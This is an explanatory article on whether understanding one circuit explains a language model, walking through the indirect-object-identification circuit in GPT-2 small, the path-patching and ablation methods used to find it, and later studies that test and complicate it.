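# Does understanding one circuit amount to understanding a large language model?

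## What a circuit is, and the argument about scale

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. Developers design the training process for a large language model, but they don't write the procedures the model follows. Training produces those procedures by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Researchers try to recover the procedures from these numbers, much as a programmer might try to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

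They usually recover a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out one identifiable task. The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper traces how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

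Whether a finding like this amounts to understanding the model depends on what understanding means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. An account of one sentence pattern can't predict the model's behaviour on arbitrary inputs, but it could still meet the definition by helping to achieve a modest practical goal.

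### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Its parameters are numbers that are learned during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input using those parameters. The major language models are all transformers, which stack many similar layers.

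At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because all the layers exchange information through it and it does no processing itself.

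Each layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head works independently of the others in its layer, and has one mechanism for choosing which tokens to copy from and another for determining what to copy. The MLP processes each token position separately, and its individual units are called MLP neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries the results of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

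After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers studying IOI mostly measure the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 test sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". But the right name received 49 per cent of the probability on average, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names, which the logit difference leaves out.

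GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and about 124 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers of 32 heads and about eight billion parameters. GPT-3 already had 96 layers in 2020.

### Circuits and the tools for finding them

Researchers can draw a model's computation as a graph, with its parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a stated behaviour. They disagree about what the nodes should be.

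The idea comes from work on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and made three claims that they themselves labelled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (sometimes a single neuron, often a combination of several) that stands for one property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle.
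2. The weights between features join them into circuits, and people can study and understand these circuits rigorously. One neuron in InceptionV1, for instance, detects cars by combining wheels in the lower part of its window with car windows in the upper part.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called this universality.

The nodes in *Zoom In* are features. Wang and colleagues instead used whole attention heads, which they noted gives a coarser circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, allows both components and features as nodes. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda calls "circuit" a fuzzy and poorly defined term. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives only an operational definition, in which a circuit is a sparse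 set of components or connections that, when preserved, recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task under a specified intervention and scoring method. A circuit therefore depends on both the task and the test procedure, and a different procedure may pick out a different circuit.

The basic intervention is ablation, switching a component off to see what depends on it. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the component's usual output as a baseline. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences. Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one input but replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input, for example the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary"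 over "John" then drops sharply, that activation carried information about which name was which.

A researcher can use these tools to assemble a candidate circuit, and then has to check its faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the whole model's behaviour on the task. Completeness is whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete, since the model may have backup components that do the same job and that the circuit omits.

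The components of a circuit can also be hard to interpret. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually. Sharkey and colleagues say attention heads have the same problem, and conclude that networks do not divide naturally into architectural components such as neurons and heads.

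The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This can work because most features are rare, so a network can keep "car" and "dog" partly in the same neurons as long as cars and dogs seldom turn up together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in very small networks. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when the features were often active, but more than two, with some interference, when they were rare. Their experiment proves that superposition can happen, but they thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Researchers were still arguing about that in 2026.

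Researchers use dictionary learning to try to undo the overlap. They train an auxiliary network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which the network also learns. Each direction is a candidate feature, and if it has one clear meaning, it makes a better circuit node than a neuron with five meanings.

### The argument from scale

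With the terms in place, the case against reading too much into one circuit is short:

1. A circuit explains one behaviour.
2. A large language model has a great many behaviours.
3. So one circuit covers a small share of the model.

Even researchers who favour studying circuits accept the opening premise. Olah and colleagues chose to study tiny subgraphs because claims about them are testable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. But they acknowledged that such claims are much smaller in scope than claims about the whole model's behaviour. If anything, the premise overstates how much a circuit explains. Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences from 15 templates, so their circuit explains the choice between two names in sentences of a few fixed forms.

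Nanda gives the most vivid support for the claim about the number of behaviours. He thinks of a model as "an enormous mass of different circuits", many of which run on any given input. Some are common, such as whatever makes a capital letter follow a full stop. Others hardly ever matter. For example, GPT-2 small has neurons for particular tokens in the footer of the terms and conditions of Etsy, the online marketplace.

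The same picture applies within a single sentence. On an IOI prompt, Nanda reckons, the model probably also runs circuits that

- assemble names and other words that span several tokens,
- register that the text is natural language, and that the language is English,
- register that the sentence has reached its second clause,
- establish that the grammar calls for an indirect object, and that the next word should be a name,
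- raise the score of every name that has already appeared,
- and adjust for how common each word is in general, which by itself favours "John" over "Mary" by a factor of two or three.

Nanda's list is an expert's guess at what must be there, and nobody had traced those circuits. But it fits the way researchers found the IOI circuit. Patching compares two prompts that differ only in their names, so anything the model does identically on both cancels out, and the logit difference removes whatever raises both names equally. The method's strength is that it isolates one mechanism among many, but this also limits what the result can explain. The IOI circuit explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" once it is already predicting a name from the text. Explaining how the model gets to that point would have to involve several of the other circuits on Nanda's list.

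The conclusion is weakest in its use of the word "share", because there is no settled way of counting circuits. If a model capitalises words after a full stop using a separate neuron for each letter of the alphabet, that could count as one circuit or 26. A circuit that runs from input to output, as the IOI circuit does, also consists of smaller ones, such as the part that detects a repeated name. Any estimate of how many circuits a model contains therefore depends heavily on what counts as one circuit.

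A more serious weakness is that the argument depends on the unstated premise that explaining one behaviour tells us little about the others. If every behaviour had its own machinery, the premise would be true and the conclusion would follow. There are two reasons to doubt the premise.

Circuits reuse the same parts, and some overlap is close to unavoidable. The IOI circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 per cent. (Wang and colleagues give 1.1 per cent because they count each head once for every token position.) The model has room for at most five circuits of that size that share no heads, and it surely does more than five things of comparable difficulty. If the shared heads do the same job each time, the tenth circuit should take much less work to explain than the first, and a catalogue of parts could cover a model far sooner than a catalogue of behaviours.

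That "if" is crucial because polysemanticity also produces overlap. A head that does one job in IOI and an unrelated job in another task belongs to both circuits, but understanding its first job doesn't help explain its second. Wang and colleagues found a case in between. Their circuit contains induction heads, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already described as heads that spot a repeated sequence and help to continue it. In IOI, the same heads mainly signal where the repeated name first occurred. The researchers recognised the heads, but could not tell from their known function what they did in IOI.

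The other reason for doubt is that methods and patterns may carry over even where the parts do not. Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, such as the fruit fly, which people study in detail to learn things that also hold for many other species. Olah and colleagues suggested that motifs, abstract patterns that recur across circuits, may matter more in the long run than any individual circuit.

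How far this goes depends on universality, for which *Zoom In* had only anecdotal evidence. Curve detectors and a few other simple features had appeared in several image networks. *Zoom In* says that if universality is mostly false, researchers will have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. Nanda distinguishes a mild version, in which similar models trained on similar data tend to reach the same solutions, from a bold one, in which a finite and manageable family of circuits underlies all models. He thinks the bold version is probably false.

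Wang and colleagues ran their own preliminary check on GPT-2 medium, the next model up in the family. The method worked there, and they again found a sparse set of heads that directly affected the output. But not all of those heads attended to the two names, which suggested that the larger model was doing something more complicated.

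## How the indirect object identification circuit works

According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any name that occurs more than once, and outputting the name that is left. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John occurs twice, so the model discards John and outputs Mary. This rule doesn't refer to grammar. It gives the right answer because these sentences always name the giver twice and the recipient once.

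Counting the names is awkward for a transformer. The model makes its prediction at the final "to", and a head at that position could attend to the names and copy them. However, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, points out that such a head gets the same result from giving 0.3 of its attention to each "John" as from giving 0.6 to a single "John". A repeated name would therefore be hard for the head to distinguish from one that occurs once. The check is much easier at the second "John", where a head only has to find an earlier copy of the current token. GPT-2 small makes the check there and then moves the result to the final "to".

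### The route through the model

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

The early heads work mainly at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads reach the same result less directly. Previous token heads first record at "went", the word after the first "John", that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", the induction heads use that record to attend to "went". The duplicate token heads and induction heads both feed into the S-inhibition heads, but not into each other. According to TransformerLens, the paper's own diagram is somewhat misleading about this last point.

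The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) are in layers 7 and 8. At the final "to", they attend to the second "John" and copy over what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output makes the name movers, in layers 9 and 10, attend less to both occurrences of "John". Name movers raise the score of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

Two negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's prediction less confident because training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which have little effect until someone removes the main name movers.

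| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signals where the name first occurred |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | signals the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
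| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | varies | replaces the name movers if they are missing |

The conference listing for Wang and colleagues still gives the number of heads as 28.

### Path patching back from the output

The researchers filled their 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common words for places and objects. Every word they inserted was one token long, so that positions lined up across sentences. They used each template with the two names in either order, which prevents the model from succeeding by always picking the first name. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*,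 ronakrm ran the model on about nine million template sentences and found that many of the errors involved particular names, such as Lisa as the giver and Katie as the recipient.

The comparison sentences for patching used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to". No name repeats, and there is no single right answer.

The researchers also used the three-name sentences to compute the averages for ablation. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would obscure which name is repeated but preserve the fact that one is. An ablated duplicate token head would then still pass on that fact. The researchers also took a separate average for each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

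Ordinary patching shows that a head matters, but it doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It measures the direct effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver, which can be either the model's final output or the input to a later head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence, and record every head's output on both.
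2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every head at its recorded output except the sender, and give the sender its output from the three-name sentence. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, feed the receiver what step 2 recorded, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so it blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. The MLPs recompute their outputs, so a route through an MLP still counts as direct. The researchers averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

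"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the output. Of the model's 144 heads, only a few in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, which made them candidates for the name movers. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's.

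Path patching identified the important heads, but the researchers needed other experiments to learn what they do. The three name movers gave the right name 0.59 of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its score (the correlation was above 0.81). To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name and computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98 per cent on the same test when the researchers reversed the sign of their output.

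The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". A head computes a query at its current position and a key at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where the key and query match best. The information it copies from there is called the value. "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key can hardly contain anything about the task, so the researchers looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". These four, called the S-inhibition heads, gave an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John".

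### Position and identity

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" in two ways. They could pass on the name itself (a token signal) or the place where it first occurred (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John", for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the token signal correct, because John is still the one giving the drink. Putting random names in the same places leaves the position signal correct and makes the token signal irrelevant. The average logit differences were:

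| | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A reversed position signal is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, even when the token signal is correct. A reversed token signal only halves the preference for the right name. The two effects roughly add up:

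logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

In the formula, each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and an unrelated token signal counts as 0. The formula's average error is 7 per cent of the normal logit difference. So the S-inhibition heads act mostly by passing on a pointer, which gives the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

The pointer probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". When the researchers patched in outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the occurrences, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). They considered the exact content of both signals an open question.

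The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values revealed four heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it, as induction heads do. Induction heads depend on previous token heads, so the researchers looked for those next and found two, 2.2 and 4.11. A similar search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added one duplicate token head and two induction heads whose attention is more diffuse.

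The researchers then checked that the position signal comes from these early heads. When they patched in the early heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the sentences instead had different names in the same positions, the figure was below 8 per cent. The early heads therefore supply the position and almost no information about the name. The S-inhibition heads presumably don't need the early heads for the name, since they attend to the second "John" directly.

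Most of the early heads behave the same way on text unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Two of the three duplicate token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and two of the four induction heads were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. This is good evidence that the labels describe what the heads do in general, at least for the heads that ranked highly.

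Induction heads take part in the circuit, which is odd because IOI doesn't depend on which word follows the first "John". The TransformerLens tutorial guesses that the model already had these heads for continuing repeated text, and that training put them to a second use because they are active only when a token repeats. The tutorial also repeats the search for the circuit with simpler methods on eight prompts and finds the same broad outline. The residual stream at the final "to" shows no preference for the right name until layer 7, and nearly all of the preference comes from the attention heads in layer 9.

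### The backup name movers

Most classes contain several heads that do much the same job, so the researchers worried that they had missed some. To check, they removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. If the account so far were right, the model would have lost most of its ability to do the task, because these heads write the answer.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads, which had contributed only slightly to the right answer before the damage, now contributed most of it. The negative name movers also lowered the right name's score by less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it.

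Of the eight backup name movers, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". The researchers chose these eight using an arbitrary cut-off, a direct effect of at least 2 per cent after the removal. They say the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

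"Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't establish why the backups exist, but it hypothesizes that the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so rewards a model for not depending on any one part. Whatever the cause, the backups are a problem for ablation, because a component whose removal causes little damage may be unimportant, or it may be important and have a backup.

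### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. In the formulas below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and K is a set of heads to remove. F of a set is the average logit difference when everything outside that set is held at its average output, so F(C) is the circuit's score and F(M ∖ K) is the score of the model without K.

For faithfulness, the gap between the two scores should be small:

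|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap for the IOI circuit is 0.46, which is 13 per cent of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance.

To show why faithfulness isn't enough, the researchers imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, which share no parts and run side by side. The model gets the right answer if either one works. Someone who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness, because C₁ alone performs as well as the whole model, but they will have missed C₂. Removing C₁ reveals the mistake. If C₁ were the complete explanation, the model would fail without it, but the model performs as well as before because C₂ still works.

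Completeness turns this into a general test. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the model alike, so this quantity, the incompleteness score, should be small:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

In the imaginary model, C₁ fails when K is all of C₁. Removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, so F(C ∖ K) is close to zero, while F(M ∖ K) is as high as before. If the proposed circuit includes both C₁ and C₂, the two scores stay close for every K.

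Minimality guards against the opposite fault, since a circuit that included every head in the model would pass the other two tests. Each head v in the circuit has to make a difference in at least one situation. There must be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which the following is large:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

The set K accounts for redundancy. In the imaginary model, removing one head from C₁ has no effect as long as C₂ is intact. If K is the whole of C₂, then C₂ is removed too, so removing the same head breaks the only circuit left, which shows that the head contributes to the task. The paper's main text misprints this formula, but the caption to its plot of the results gives it correctly, as does *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a short teaching summary.

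The IOI circuit passes the minimality test, though some heads barely pass. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24. Restoring head 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01, and restoring head 7.3 alone raises it to 0.43. Two of the backup name movers change the score by only 0.04, about 1 per cent of the model's logit difference.

The circuit fails the completeness test. Its 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets K, too many to try, so the researchers sampled them. They removed random sets, removed whole classes such as all the name movers, and ran a greedy search, which builds K by repeatedly adding the head that most increases the incompleteness score. The random sets and whole classes gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure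 is a coincidence).

After such a removal, the circuit and the model differ only in the heads the circuit leaves out. A score of 3.09 therefore means those heads can have an effect nearly as large as the whole behaviour. The researchers couldn't say what those heads were doing. The removed sets usually mixed heads from several classes (one combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head), so they didn't indicate any particular missing part.

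Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and the heads with diffuse attention. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's. But completeness tests using random sets of heads and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, while the full circuit passed them. Both circuits did about equally badly on the greedy search. The full circuit's 13 additional heads made the explanation more complete, but the faithfulness score did not reflect this.

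### An adversarial test and the remaining gaps

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model rules out "John" because the name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The model then rated the wrong name more likely in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the errors came from repeating "Mary" and not from the longer prompt.

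This supports the account, because the researchers derived the weakness from the mechanism before finding it, though they concede that trial and error could have turned up the same trick. The result also shows a limit of the three-step rule. When both names are repeated, the rule discards both and gives no answer, yet the model still prefers the right name in about three-quarters of cases. The researchers noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "John" and the second "Mary" in these prompts, but their analysis doesn't cover this behavior.

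The circuit also has gaps on the original sentences, the largest being that it leaves out the MLPs. IOI mostly involves moving information between positions, so it made sense to start with the attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those layers together lowered the average logit difference to −1.1, so the model needs at least some of them. Every measurement of the circuit left the MLPs running, so the 87 per cent figure includes whatever they contribute.

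Removing only the first MLP layer also made the model prefer the wrong name. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, this may have little to do with IOI, because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify the input tokens mainly from the first MLP layer's output, so removing that layer damages almost everything the model does. The tutorial describes the evidence for this explanation as only suggestive.

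Wang and colleagues also didn't explain the effect of layer norm, a rescaling step that the model applies to the residual stream before each layer reads it. They couldn't say why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They looked for heads that directly affect those heads' queries and found none with a significant effect. They also lacked the time to check in the weights how the duplicate token heads detect a repeated token, or to work out how the induction heads produce a position signal.

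Wang et al. described their work as, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model. In line with their comparison to a model organism, they expected some of their findings to occur elsewhere. Their candidates included pointers, backup heads and heads that push against the right answer. They had early evidence for the last of these, since the negative name movers also lowered the right token's score on the repeated random sequences, where the right token is the one that came next the first time.

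## What later tests found about the IOI circuit

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that IOI has become the most widely used task for testing methods that find circuits. Researchers have therefore studied this behaviour unusually closely, but they still don't fully understand it. Later work mostly supports the roles that Wang and colleagues gave to individual heads, but casts more doubt on the three-step rule and on the idea that the task has a single circuit with a definite boundary.

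### Copy suppression

Later research has largely explained the negative name movers, two heads that lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why they do this. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text as well as on IOI sentences. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its score. This keeps the model from copying too confidently. On an IOI prompt, the name movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary", so head 10.7 lowers it.

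Copy suppression also explains part of the model's resilience to damage. If researchers remove the name movers, the earlier layers predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the negative name movers had a weaker effect after such a removal.

### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on sentences that repeat both names, where the three-step rule gives no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and their TripleIO prompts mention Mary once more. They generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the average logit difference:

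| | Original IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Published circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit with added edges | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The published circuit does better on the new prompts than the model it is supposed to explain. This happens because researchers run a circuit alone by replacing everything that travels along other paths with averages. In the original sentences only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes the paths from the second "John" into the duplicate token and induction heads, but leaves out the same paths from other positions. When "Mary" repeats too, the circuit has no path to carry this information, so the S-inhibition heads receive a signal about "John" alone and always steer the name movers away from that name.

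Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second "John". It is an artefact of the test. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". The problem couldn't show up with the original sentences because they repeat only one name.

To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, the researchers repeated the path-patching search on them. They found the same 26 heads. The DoubleIO circuit needed 10 more edges, which carry information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit needed 20 more. Both circuits kept all 110 original edges, which make up 92 per cent of the DoubleIO circuit and 85 per cent of the TripleIO circuit. The two circuits reach 77 and 78 per cent of the full model's logit difference, respectively.

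The S-inhibition heads now receive two conflicting signals, and it is only partly clear how the model chooses between them. It helps that heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to the second "John". The order of the names also matters: the model's logit difference averages about 2.8 when Mary comes first and 1.2 when John does, apparently because head 2.2, a previous token head, responds more strongly to whichever name came first. The rule "discard any repeated name" therefore describes what these heads do when one name repeats, but it leaves out the underlying mechanism, which weighs signals against each other.

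When the wording changes more, a circuit found on one version of IOI may not work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote seven variants of IOI that changed the number of people, the grammar (active or passive, for example) or the kind of name. They ran an automatic search on each variant, kept the top 5 per cent of the model's edges, and tested whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. In six of the seven pairs they compared for GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant's sentences. In the seventh pair, neither did.

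Both studies can be right because they tested different things. Nainani and colleagues added sentences to the original templates and counted shared heads, while Rai and colleagues made broader changes and tested sets of edges. The same heads may pass information along different edges when the sentence is built differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Franco and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they traced IOI circuits prompt by prompt. The circuits fell into families that depended on the template, and a name mover could carry different signals in different families while keeping its general role.

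### Errors involving "the keys"

Changing the object in an IOI prompt can matter more than changing the grammar. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and found an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues' figure was 99.3 per cent.

The two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name scored higher than the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate its most likely continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. A model that writes "the" or "his" fails the second test but may still pass the first. The right name received only 49 per cent of the probability on average in the original study, so a lower score on the second test is unsurprising.

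The failures were concentrated in prompts where John gave "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the 255 with the other seven objects. The pattern held when the researchers regenerated the prompts with five different random seeds, with failure rates for "the keys" between 75 and 93 per cent. People don't only give keys to other people, so the model may often be continuing with something other than a name. If so, the failures arise outside the published circuit, which covers only the choice between the two names.

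The researchers looked for an internal cause of the failures using a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. If the model was failing because it confused door keys with encryption keys, removing this feature should have improved accuracy on the "keys" prompts. Accuracy instead fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. The feature also ranked first in only one of the five runs. The behavioural finding is solid, but its mechanism is still unknown.

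### Stricter statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how close published circuits come to an ideal. They put six circuits through three tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a randomly chosen prompt, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other.
- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the score of what remains should bear no relation to the full model's score.
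- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

Two of the six circuits were built into the model by hand, and both passed all three tests. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for induction passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing the documentation of computer code passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year than the one in the prompt failed all three tests.

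The hard-coded circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests, but the tests are very strict. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on nearly every sentence fails the equivalence test, as a useless one would, and the IOI circuit was known to reach only 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits were far from random subnetworks. Their results are a reason to treat the IOI circuit as an approximation with imprecise boundaries, but they don't show that Wang and colleagues picked the wrong heads.

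### Automatic search and the choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, which is slow. ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023), automates the search. It represents the model as a graph of heads and MLPs, works backwards from the output, and deletes every edge whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Developers need tasks with known circuits to test such an algorithm. IOI became one of the standard tasks, and an algorithm does well on it if it recovers the published edges.

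This use of the circuit assumes that there is one correct set of edges. Chen and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption by running ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The algorithm returned different circuits. The type of ablation made a much larger difference. The circuits averaged 353 edges when deleted edges carried activations from an altered prompt, and 2,195 when deleted edges carried zeros.

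*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method and that a good average can hide failures on individual prompts. It also reports that many researchers who test a circuit keep all the outgoing connections of every component in it, including those the search rejected. Testing only the selected connections lowered accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score such as 87 per cent therefore means little unless the researchers describe how they obtained it.

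### Different subgraphs with the same score

Chen and colleagues then deliberately searched for rival circuits. They used a method that learns which of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,500 edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier result. For IOI they found two subgraphs, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as random sets of that size would. Over 20 runs, the subgraphs averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy and had only 11 edges in common.

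Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no unique mechanism. They think several mechanisms coexist in the model and are all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. They still see value in circuit discovery, but think each result is one of many valid realisations.

The evidence for non-uniqueness is strong, but some of it fits poorly with the idea of several independent mechanisms. If the two subgraphs were separate routes to the answer, removing one would leave the other working. But removing either one cut the model's accuracy to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing between two names. The 11 edges the subgraphs share also look like a common core, since they score over 90 per cent on their own.

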